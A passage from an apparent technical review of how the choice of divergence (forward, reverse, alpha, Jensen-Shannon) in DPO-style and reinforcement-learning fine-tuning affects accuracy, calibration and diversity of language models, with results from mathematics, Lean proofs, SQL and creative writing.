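The trade-off is less clear than it looks because the forward-penalty model does barely better than guessing, so some of its variety may reflect how little it learned from the preferences. The diversity measures also count different wordings rather than functionally different answers. Temperature had a much larger effect on diversity. Raising it from 1 to 1.4 increased the reverse-penalty model's distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, but the study did not measure how much this reduced quality.

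GPT-4 preferred the Jensen-Shannon model's answers to the reverse-KL model's on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, although the reverse-KL model had slightly higher accuracy. The alpha-divergence model did worse than the Jensen-Shannon model and slightly better than the forward-KL one. On film reviews, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at the same divergence from the reference model. PPO became unstable when Wang and colleagues used forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalties in the reward, because those penalties were much larger.

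They also tracked expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It rose during training, and a larger β limited the rise. They proved that two models' calibration errors differ by at most 2√(2·KL), averaged over prompts. Since calibration error cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.125 on each prompt.

A forward penalty does not always preserve diversity, though these results are sometimes taken to show that it does. GX-Chen and colleagues later showed that it can still leave the target concentrated on one answer.

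### Fitting the optimal policy

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, returned to the distance between policy and target, but without writing the target down. They take the usual RLHF target as the optimal policy and use preference pairs to move the policy towards it. For a pair, let s = σ(β log t(A) − β log t(B)), the probability that the model's implied reward assigns to people preferring A. The label says that A won, and a small constant ε softens it to (1 − ε, ε). The loss is the chosen f-divergence between the two-way distributions (s, 1 − s) and (1 − ε, ε):

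(1 − ε) · f(s/(1 − ε)) + ε · f((1 − s)/ε).

With forward KL and ε near zero, this becomes −log s, the DPO loss. With reverse KL, it becomes the loss of EXO, a method from *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024).

Both losses are lowest at s = 1 − ε, but their gradients differ in size elsewhere. At ε = 0.001, when the model gives both rankings of a pair equal odds (s = 0.5), the gradient has size 0.5 under forward KL and 1.7 under reverse KL. For a badly misranked pair, with s about 0.007, it has size 0.99 under forward KL and 0.08 under reverse KL. Reverse KL thus concentrates training on pairs that the model could easily learn to rank correctly and has little effect on the pairs it misranks most badly, which may help when those pairs are mislabeled.

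For the comparison below, GPT-4 judged answers from Pythia 2.8B to 100 prompts per task. The "starting model" is the model before preference training, and the "preferred answer" is the winner of each pair in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries: wins against starting model | Summaries: against preferred answer | Dialogue: against starting model | Dialogue: against preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
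| DPO (forward KL) | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| EXO (reverse KL) | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| f-PO, α = 0.9 | 84.0% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 56.0% |

With 100 prompts, gaps of a few points could be noise, but DPO's deficit was far larger. The deficit shrank when a reward model scored several answers per prompt. DPO then beat the starting model 70.0% of the time on summaries and 75.5% on dialogue, while f-PO beat it 87.5% and 85.0% of the time.

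The best setting in these experiments was near reverse KL, but in Han and colleagues' larger tests, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models, the tuned α was between 0.01 and 0.075, close to forward KL. For these larger tests, they built on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of the answer. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, f-PO's length-adjusted win rates were 0.6 to 2.2 points above SimPO's, with a best score of 45.3%. One model gained 4.8 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. However, at α = 0.01 the loss is almost identical to SimPO's, so the divergence is unlikely to explain these gains. None of the tests measured diversity.

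### What DPO minimises

Some authors say that DPO uses reverse KL, and others say that it minimises forward KL. Much of the disagreement disappears once they specify which two distributions each term compares.

Wang and colleagues use "divergence" for the penalty, which measures the policy's distance from the reference model. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* uses it for the distance between the policy and the optimal policy, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats its conclusion that DPO minimises this distance in the wrong direction. Han and colleagues mean the same distance in the same order but call it reverse KL, because they write the policy first in every f-divergence. Three of them later adopted the more common name in Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. That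 paper trained image generators with the divergence in the other direction, KL(policy‖optimal policy), and matched or beat existing methods, including DPO.

| Source | Name given | Divergence meant |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reverse KL | KL(policy‖reference) |
| *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* | Forward KL | KL(optimal policy‖policy) |
| Han and colleagues | Reverse KL | KL(optimal policy‖policy) |
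| Li, Xu and colleagues | Forward KL | KL(optimal policy‖policy) |

DPO's reverse KL penalty determines its target. DPO approaches that target by minimizing a forward KL, whereas reinforcement learning with the same penalty approaches it by minimizing a reverse KL.

For pairs of answers, DPO's expected loss is exactly a forward KL plus a constant. If a share p of people prefer answer A and the model predicts a share s, the KL is from (p, 1 − p) to (s, 1 − s). For distributions over whole answers, the equivalence requires many answers per prompt, sampled from the reference model. It then applies to a blend proportional to policy^β · reference^(1−β), compared with a similarly softened target, rather than to the policy itself.

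This softening can hide a loss of coverage. If the target and the reference model both give two answers probability 0.5 each, but the policy has drifted to 0.999 and 0.001, the forward KL from the target to the policy is 2.76. At β = 0.1, the blend is about (0.67, 0.33), so the forward KL from the target to the blend is only 0.058 and the reverse KL is 0.056. A policy can therefore nearly lose an answer while both divergences stay small, so the fact that DPO minimises a forward KL is weak evidence that it preserves variety.

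### Weighting entropy separately

A different approach keeps the reverse penalty but changes the balance between its two parts, the policy's entropy H and the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, and Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, give the two parts separate weights. Both papers use the letter α for an entropy weight that has nothing to do with alpha-divergences. Writing w for the weight of entropy relative to cross-entropy, the objective is

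expected reward − β · [cross-entropy(policy, reference) − w · H(policy)].

At w = 1 this is the usual objective. Otherwise the target is the usual one raised to the power 1/w and rescaled, so w acts as a temperature on whole answers. The DPO loss needs only one change, a factor of w on the policy's term:

−log σ(wβ · log[policy(A)/policy(B)] − β · log[reference(A)/reference(B)]).

Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues' method, sets w above 1. They motivate it with a population in which 80% prefer one answer and 20% another. If the reference model rates the two equally, the target distribution favors the majority's answer by odds of (80/20)^(1/(wβ)). At β = 0.1, the minority's answer has a probability of about one in a million when w = 1 and 20% when w = 10.

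But w = 10 also takes the tenth root of the reference model's probabilities, so text that was ten billion times less likely under the reference model becomes only ten times less likely. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values of w worked best. At w = 2, the minority's answer still gets only about 0.1%, so most settings that preserve quality fall far short of proportional representation. They also note that some disagreement is noise. Raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the dialogue dataset used in the study, and a model that reproduced every disagreement would also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

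### Soft Preference Learning and sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature also increases variety, but it flattens each token's distribution separately, which can change which answer is most likely. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens with X 55% of the time and Y 45% of the time. After X it continues with P (90%) or Q (10%), while Y has only one continuation. The most likely answer is X followed by P, at 49.5%. At temperature 2, that answer falls to about 39% and the Y answer rises to about 47%, making Y the most likely.

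| | X, then P | X, then Q | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Sampling temperature 2 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| w = 2 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The higher temperature puts Y ahead, while w = 2 keeps the original order. Keeping the order does not guarantee fluent text, because flattening the distribution over whole answers favours openings with many possible continuations, and a garbled opening may have many. The training data may matter more, because the pairs contain mostly fluent answers, so training on them should do little to make gibberish more likely.

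Slocum and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B Instruct on dialogues and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature sampling on all nine pairs and beat every sampling method on six. These methods included min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the top candidate to help keep text coherent at high temperatures. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model named the doctor Amelia in both published examples. At temperature 1.4 its output broke down into stray code and non-words, while the model trained with w = 2 varied the name and produced readable text.

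The repeated-sampling experiment used a different Mistral 7B model, trained on general preference data, and 200 problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | DPO, temperature 1.2 | w = 1.1 | w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8 | 98.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
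| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, easy | 92.8 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 86.1 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

Extra entropy helped only on hard problems, and the best weight, w, differed between GSM8K and MATH. On hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning with w = 1.1 needed 84 samples to match DPO with 128, but with w = 1.2 it did worse than DPO. With one attempt, DPO was best in every group, by a wide margin on the easy and medium problems. Between 30% and 40% of DPO's 128 final answers were repeats, and Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more unique answers on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. Soft Preference Learning's advantage over adjusting the temperature was at most about four points on hard problems. When both methods used min-p, DPO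 did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

The calibration tests used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. DPO made the model less calibrated than it was before preference training. Raising w reversed this and soon made calibration better than the original model's, at similar accuracy. Values of w slightly above 1 improved both calibration and accuracy compared with DPO. For a one-letter answer, though, flattening the distribution over whole answers is almost the same as flattening the distribution over tokens, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature works well in this case.

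To test the range of viewpoints, they sampled 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass questionnaire, and GPT-4o mini rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. For the median statement, ratings varied about as much at w = 2 as under DPO at temperature 1.4, in both cases more than under standard DPO. The w = 2 responses were much more coherent than those from DPO at temperature 1.4. The test measured only spread, so it does not show whether the model expressed each view as often as any real population holds it.

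### Lowering entropy

Omura and colleagues' method, H-DPO, uses the same loss but usually sets w below 1. They start from a case where reverse KL is not mode-seeking enough. When they fit one Gaussian to a distribution with two close peaks, the reverse-KL fit spreads over both and puts probability in the valley between them. With w = 0.6, the fit settles on one peak.

The model is Mistral 7B, trained with β = 0.01 and three random seeds. Scores are percentages with standard errors. HumanEval tests programming, MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following. Entropy is per token at temperature 1.

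| w | Entropy | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 26.40 ± 1.76 | 28.77 ± 0.45 | 31.83 ± 0.17 | 59.63 ± 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 27.77 ± 1.39 | 30.70 ± 0.39 | 32.37 ± 0.03 | 60.17 ± 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.83 ± 2.32 | 29.63 ± 0.45 | 32.30 ± 0.17 | 60.93 ± 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.66 ± 1.23 | 27.77 ± 0.67 | 31.93 ± 0.19 | 59.90 ± 0.59 |

The gains are small, and the GSM8K differences are within the noise. Lowering β to 0.009 instead did not reproduce the gains. With Llama 3.2 1B, setting w to 0.95 raised three of the four scores slightly but cut the programming score from 2.7% to 0.7%.

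A lower w reduces variety at a fixed temperature, but the model's accuracy then holds up better at higher temperatures. At equal accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the low-w models had higher entropy than DPO. On GSM8K, they also generally had better pass@k when Omura and colleagues tried several temperatures for each model. Slocum and colleagues improved results on hard GSM8K problems with the opposite adjustment, but they used a β ten times as large and selected problems that a similar model rarely solved.

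On HumanEval, w = 1.1 did best when k, the number of attempts, exceeded 100. Omura and colleagues explain the contrast with GSM8K by the rule of thumb that a mathematics problem has one correct answer, which favours low entropy, while a programming task has many valid solutions, which favours high entropy. Yet with a single attempt, the best weight on the same programming tasks was 0.95, so the best weight also depended on the number of attempts.

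## Mathematics, proof and code: few correct results, many routes

Mathematics is the usual example for the first half of the rule. A competition problem has one correct number, so a mode-seeking divergence should suit it. But the policy reaches that number only after choosing how to start and how to continue. Suppose algebra solves most of the training problems, a counting argument solves the rest, and the wording of a new problem doesn't show which method it needs. If the policy tries counting in 5% of its attempts, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts uses it is 99.4%. If training cuts that share to 0.05%, the probability falls to about 5%.

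Although these tasks require only one answer, trying varied methods helps because it can be unclear which will work, even when only one result is correct. Formal proof is the clearest case. Lean, a proof assistant, checks each step of a proof by computer and accepts any valid proof, so a single theorem can have many acceptable proofs. A prover needs only one of them, but for a hard theorem, the only proof it can find may be one it rarely generates.

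### How pass@1 and pass@k come apart

If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, or pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Raising p from 50% to 90% adds 40 points to that problem's pass@1 and almost nothing to its pass@256. Reducing p from 2% to zero lowers pass@1 by 2 points and pass@256 by 99 points.

For example, before training, a model might solve eight of ten problems in 50% of attempts and the other two in 2%. Training could then raise the success rate to 90% on the eight and reduce it to zero on the other two.

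| Attempts | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| 6 | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

Pass@1 nearly doubles, but the original model does better when each model gets six or more attempts. Maximising average reward favours this trade-off because the two hard problems contribute almost nothing to the average.

### Fitting the filtered model

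Kruszewski and colleagues, who blame the divergence rather than the target for the lost routes, built a method called α-DPG to test that view. It applies f-DPG, with alpha-divergences, to the filtered model. One training step works as follows:

1. Sample four proofs of each theorem from the current policy and check them in Lean.
2. Estimate Z, the share of the original model's proofs that are correct, by averaging original(y)/policy(y) over the samples and counting wrong proofs as zero.
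3. Set target(y) to original(y)/Z for each correct proof and to zero for each wrong one.
4. Give each proof the pseudo-reward (target(y)/policy(y))^(1−α) − 1, and cut it to 10 if it is higher.
5. Subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other samples for the same theorem, then raise or lower the proof's probability accordingly.

Four samples give a rough estimate of Z, but estimating it in advance from 128 samples brought no clear benefit.

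The earlier model with two valid proofs shows what α does. Its filtered target gives the proofs probabilities of 75% and 25%. Suppose the policy has drifted to 90% and 2%, with the remaining 8% on wrong proofs.

| | Common proof | Rare proof | Wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target/policy | 0.83 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Pseudo-reward, α = 0 (forward KL) | −0.17 | 10 (11.5 before the cut) | −1 |
| Pseudo-reward, α = 0.5 | −0.09 | 2.54 | −1 |
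| Pseudo-reward, α = 0.999 | −0.0002 | 0.003 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, all correct proofs get about the same pseudo-reward and all wrong ones get 1 less, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1. At α = 0, a rare correct proof gets a large bonus as long as the policy gives it too little probability.

Kruszewski and colleagues also prove an identity that separates the cost of errors from the cost of lost variety. If c is the probability that the policy answers correctly, then for α between 0 and 1

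D(policy, target) = (1 − c^α) / (α(1 − α)) + c^α · D(policy's correct answers, target),

where the last divergence rescales the policy's correct answers to sum to 1. The first term charges for wrong answers and the second for wrong proportions among the right ones. An error rate of 1% costs 0.01 when α is near 0 and about 10 when α is 0.999. Dropping a correct answer that holds half of the target's probability has an unlimited cost as α approaches 0, but costs only log 2, about 0.69, when α is near 1. At α = 0.999 it would therefore be worth dropping that answer if doing so lowered the error rate by 0.07 percentage points.

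Their example has three possible answers, of which the first and third are correct and equally likely in the target. A policy at (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) is wrong about a third of the time but gives the two correct answers equal probability. A policy at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is wrong only 10% of the time but strongly favours one correct answer over the other. The more balanced policy has the lower divergence when α is near 0 (0.42 against 0.57), while the more accurate one has the lower divergence at α = 0.9 (1.33 against 3.47).

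### What happened in Lean

The experiment started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter prover, and used about 10,000 solvable theorems from a public collection, with 200 held back for testing. Each trained model wrote 256 proofs of each test theorem at temperature 1. Plain GRPO had no KL penalty, and the version with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs had a very weak one (β = 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the strong penalty). The last column is the exponential of the reported tactic entropy, where a tactic is a command that turns a proof goal into simpler ones.

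| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Effective number of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 5.2 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 14.4 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 8.4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 14.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 14.2 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 10.4 |
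| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 5.4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 4.8 |

Settings near reverse KL matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on the first attempt, while settings near forward KL proved the most theorems in 256 attempts. GRPO gained almost 15 points on the first attempt, but the original model caught up at about 16 attempts and finished with 173 theorems proved, compared with GRPO's 162. The setting with α at 0.25 proved 177.

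The top methods differ by only a few theorems, each worth half a point. The best α-DPG model proved three more theorems than GRPO with a strong KL penalty and scored 1.3 points higher on the first attempt. At α = 0.9, α-DPG did about as well as GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs. A developer who wants coverage can therefore get most of it from older methods, but α-DPG adds a single setting that moves a model along the whole range between first-attempt accuracy and coverage.

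Pass@1 rose unevenly with α. Increasing α from 0 to 0.9 added 5.2 points, and increasing it from 0.9 to 0.997 added another 5.2. Coverage was erratic at high α, with pass@256 at 84.5% for α = 0.95, 86.0% for 0.96 and 81.5% for 0.97. At α = 0.96, the model nearly matched GRPO's precision and the original model's coverage, but the neighbouring values suggest that luck played a part in this result.

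To see where the losses came from, Kruszewski and colleagues called a theorem easy if at least 80% of a model's attempts succeeded, medium if 20% to 80% did and hard if less than 20% did. GRPO and α-DPG with α at 0.999 made many medium theorems and some hard ones easy, but other medium and hard theorems became unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α at 0.25, or with GRPO and a strong KL penalty, fewer theorems became easier but only three became unsolvable, which is the same trade-off as in the ten-problem example.

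The proofs also became more alike. Models that used a wider range of tactics generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1, though the tactic counts include failed proofs, so part of the drop in variety comes from losing bad attempts. On one closely examined test theorem, the GRPO-trained model produced the same proof in all 16 attempts. The original model already assigned high probability to the trained models' proofs, which fits the view that training narrowed the range of existing proofs and added few new ones.

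This evidence all comes from one task and one starting model, and Kruszewski and colleagues leave ordinary programming for later work. Without the cut at 10, training was unstable for α of 0.5 or less. They tested every model at temperature 1, but Chen and colleagues had found much lower temperatures best for pass@1 in code, so a low-α model might recover some precision at a lower temperature. The choice of α would then matter less than it appears to in the table.

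### Rehearsing what the model already knows

α-DPG changes how the policy approaches the target on every problem. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep ordinary reinforcement learning for hard problems and use a divergence only where the original model already does well. Their method is called DPH-RL.

Before training, the original model answers each problem eight times. A problem is a candidate for rehearsal if the model answers correctly at least six times for a Llama model or seven for a Qwen model. The model then answers each candidate once more, and the method stores that answer only if it is correct. All remaining problems go into an exploration set, where the policy learns from the reward with no KL penalty. On the rehearsal set, a divergence from the original model replaces the reward. This divergence can be computed from stored probabilities, so the original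 model does not have to run during training.

With forward KL, the rehearsal loss is log original(y) − log policy(y) for the stored answer y, which amounts to fine-tuning the policy on the original model's own correct answers. Because the method discards incorrect answers, this also fits the policy to the filtered model under forward KL, but only on problems that the model has mastered. The Jensen-Shannon version is gentler because it stops pushing once the policy gives the stored answer the same probability as the original model did. As the policy's probability for that answer approaches zero, the Jensen-Shannon loss levels off at ½ log 2, about 0.35, whereas forward KL keeps rising. Both versions use only one stored answer per problem, so the method can preserve several ways of working across a set of problems but has no direct way to preserve several solutions to the same problem.

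In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues built a model that answered database questions in five styles and then trained it further. Most of its answers ended up in a single style when they used a reverse KL penalty, but it kept several styles when they used forward KL.

The main tests used SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on the Bird benchmark, then tested on Bird, on a second SQL benchmark, Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems not used in training. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. "One answer" means the model always picks its most likely next token. The mathematics column shows average pass@k, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the set. The alpha values follow this report's numbering.

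| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Rehearsal, α = 0.8 | 60.1% | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Rehearsal, α = 0.2 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 83.6% | 58.8% |
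| Rehearsal, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Rehearsal, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Ordinary training on SQL lowered mathematics scores by 8 to 12 points, but rehearsal with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon almost eliminated this forgetting. Models trained without rehearsal could also solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. First-attempt scores on Bird hardly depended on the divergence, apart from a small gain for Jensen-Shannon. Coverage did not fully recover in the 8B models, none of which reached the original's pass@16 on either SQL benchmark after training. A 32B model's pass@16 on Bird, however, rose from 79.8% to 80.8% with forward KL and 81.9% with Jensen-Shannon, while GRPO lowered it to 78.8%.

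Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of KL, but the reverse-KL run also applied reinforcement learning to every problem, including the easy ones, and had no stored answers. The rehearsal run at α = 0.8 is a fairer comparison because it shares the forward-KL run's rehearsal design but uses a divergence close to reverse KL. It scored 57.9% in mathematics, which closes most of the gap between 48.5% and 61.0% without moving far towards forward KL. The direction mattered more on Spider, where the same run did no better than the reverse penalty and scores rose steadily as the divergence moved towards forward KL. On Bird itself, the reverse penalty had slightly higher pass@16 than forward-KL rehearsal.

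The reverse-KL run may also be mislabeled. The run follows the standard GRPO implementation, which usually puts the K3 estimator in the loss, and Shah and colleagues showed that this produces a forward-KL penalty on each token. If the code did that here, both runs used a forward penalty, but GRPO applied it to the policy's own answers and rehearsal applied it to the original model's. Once the policy stops using a method, it no longer generates answers on which the penalty could restore that method, whereas rehearsal keeps stored answers in the training data.

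The mathematics results below average seven test sets. Accuracy is the mean over single attempts, and pass@k again uses 8 to 64 attempts.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: pass@k | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.0% | 55.1% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 20.9% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 67.7% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 20.1% | 49.6% | 40.6% | 68.0% |
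| Rehearsal, forward KL | 21.3% | 54.4% | 41.4% | 70.4% |
| Rehearsal, Jensen-Shannon | 22.1% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 70.7% |

Covering more routes did not make these models less precise. Among the trained models, the rehearsal runs had the best pass@k and the best or nearly the best accuracy. The Lean trade-off may be absent because rehearsal applies only to problems that the model already gets right, so training on the stored answers does not reinforce errors. Reinforcement learning can still sharpen the policy on all other problems.

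### Comparisons that disagree

Three direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL in mathematics give three different results.

| Source | What the divergence compares | Trained model | Measure | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | The policy with the reference model, as a penalty | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Pass@16 | Reverse |
| Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *B-OPSD* | The policy with a copy of the original model that also sees a hint | Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | Mean accuracy of single attempts | Forward |
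| Piskorz and colleagues | The policy with a larger teacher | Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | Pass@1 and pass@10 | Similar on pass@1, forward on pass@10 |

The first two go against the simple expectation that reverse KL improves precision and forward KL improves coverage. Reverse KL scored higher on a measure of coverage in the first, and forward KL scored higher on precision in the second.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* introduces FRPO, which penalizes each token for its own distance from the reference model and for that of every later token, since an early choice affects what comes later. The paper compares the forward and reverse directions of the penalty on six sets of problems. With the K3 estimator, the reverse penalty led on five of the six, including MATH500 (84.8% to 75.6%) and AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems (32.2% to 22.3%). The forward penalty led on AIME 2025 (18.9%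 to 11.8%). When an average penalty was subtracted as a baseline, the reverse penalty's score on MATH500 fell to 68.3%, below the forward penalty's 75.2%. These results are weak evidence about the two directions in general because they depend so much on a detail of the estimator.

Their explanation, that a forward penalty keeps entropy too high for mathematics, is a conjecture. Noise could also be responsible, because FRPO estimates the forward penalty from the policy's own samples. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, that token adds about 2,600 to the estimated penalty when sampled, but the policy samples it only once in a thousand times. Go and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted policies to rare targets with forward KL.

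Xu and colleagues train a model, the student, against a frozen copy of itself. The student first writes a short brief on each problem, with relevant principles, a suggested approach and likely mistakes, but no final answer. It then writes up to 1,024 tokens of a solution without seeing the brief. The frozen copy, which does see the brief, supplies next-token probabilities for each position. The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 attempts per problem, for training in which the student rewrites the briefs as it improves. HMMT is another mathematics competition for students.

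| Divergence | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.5% | 23.1% |
| Forward KL | 57.5% | 28.6% |
| Reverse KL | 54.2% | 26.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 52.9% | 25.6% |

Forward KL also beat reverse KL on both competitions when the briefs stayed fixed and when worked solutions replaced them. On AIME 2024, though, the 3.3-point gap is 12 correct answers out of 360, and each score is the highest that any of four checkpoints achieved on the test itself.

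It is also unclear how much this forward KL makes the student cover the teacher's options. The loss sums one term per vocabulary entry, teacher · log(teacher/student), and the runs behind the forward-KL scores cap each term at 0.05. An entry above the cap produces no gradient of its own. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.5 each, the cap already applies to a token that the student gives 0.45. When the student has drifted to 0.999 and 0.001, the plain forward gradient on the neglected token is −0.499, as before, but the capped loss gives about +0.0005, which pushes the token's probability slightly further down. In this setup, forward KL mainly makes small adjustments where student and teacher nearly agree and barely restores missing options, so its success is weak evidence for mass-covering in mathematics.

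At test time these models could also write up to 38,912 tokens per solution, enough to try one approach, find the mistake and start another. Because a single attempt can include several routes, keeping more than one available may raise pass@1 itself. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but it would help explain why a sharper student was not more accurate.

The September 2026 study by Piskorz and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison because it varies the direction of the divergence, the source of the text and the learning rate separately, with three runs per setting in its main experiments. The advantage on pass@10 appeared in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, when there were three numbers and the student wrote the text. A Qwen student showed the same pattern. Countdown suits the question well because a target can often be reached in several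 ways and a program can check any of them.

Two of their other results limit the conclusion. On a harder puzzle with four numbers, the source of the text mattered more than the direction of the KL, and students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15 points higher with either direction. On longer mathematics solutions, averaging 622 tokens instead of about 100, reverse KL on the student's own text gave the best accuracy on MATH500. That comparison had only one run per setting, and the best checkpoints ranged from 53.3% to 59.0%, against 53.1% for the untrained student.

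The starting models may explain some of the remaining disagreement. FRPO started from a base model, which spreads its probability widely, including over many poor answers, so narrowing it can help even when it gets 16 attempts. The two distillation studies used models that had already been instruction-tuned, which usually removes much of that spread. The comparisons also use different target distributions. A penalty keeps the policy near a reference model that is often wrong, so covering the reference's whole distribution preserves some of its errors, while covering that of a good teacher or a filtered model preserves fewer.

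### When one attempt has to be right

The first half of the rule holds best when the user gets a single, fairly short attempt. In Lean, models trained with the settings nearest reverse KL proved about 72% of the theorems on the first try, compared with about 62% for those nearest forward KL. For code, MAD-OPD makes a separate argument that a program has to commit to one design to run at all.

Mode-seeking also helps when the model can make many attempts but nothing can identify the right one. Pass@16 on an SQL benchmark relies on stored correct results to check each query. A person who asks a database a new question has no such results and can't tell from the output whether a query is right, so sixteen different queries are of little use. Much the same applies to mathematics problems without a proof checker, where a common substitute is to sample many solutions and take the most frequent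 result. Suppose a model reaches the right number in 30% of its solutions and one particular wrong number in 45%. In 64 attempts the right number will almost certainly turn up, but the most frequent result will usually be the wrong one. Training needs to make the right number more common than the wrong one, and a high pass@64 doesn't show whether it has.

With a reliable checker, the best model depends on how many attempts the user can make. In Lean, GRPO did better than the original model with a few attempts per theorem, but the original model did better with dozens. With hundreds, the α-DPG models near forward KL did better than both. The theorems were the same in all three cases, so a user could not have chosen between the models by counting acceptable proofs.

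A model that will get only one attempt in the end may still need coverage earlier, if another round of reinforcement learning follows. Piskorz and colleagues further trained students from the three-number puzzle, using rewards on a four-number version. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly, and then their rewards collapsed. Students distilled with forward KL on the teacher's text at the same rate started near zero, improved steadily and finished among the best. So did students distilled with reverse KL on the teacher's text at a higher learning rate, so forward KL was not the only way to leave room for later training.

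## Creative writing and other open-ended requests

In creative writing, people want variety for its own sake, whereas a theorem prover needs many routes because only one of them may work. The second half of the rule, that tasks with many acceptable answers call for a mass-covering divergence, should therefore hold most clearly here. A direct test would train the same model on the same stories, changing only the divergence, and compare the quality and variety of the stories it writes. Literature searches found no such experiment, so the evidence for this half of the rule in creative writing is indirect. The best-documented methods for making models' stories more varied kept the usual divergence and changed the preference pairs, the reward or the prompt.

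### Judging one story and judging a set

Sets of stories are hard for human readers to compare. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), five of the paper's authors compared two sets of four stories at a time without knowing which model had written them. They read summaries because eight full stories were too much to keep in mind, so they could not judge style. Their agreement on which set contained the best story was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That question also favours variety, because if two models write equally well on average, the one whose stories are more uneven in quality is more likely to have written the best of the eight.

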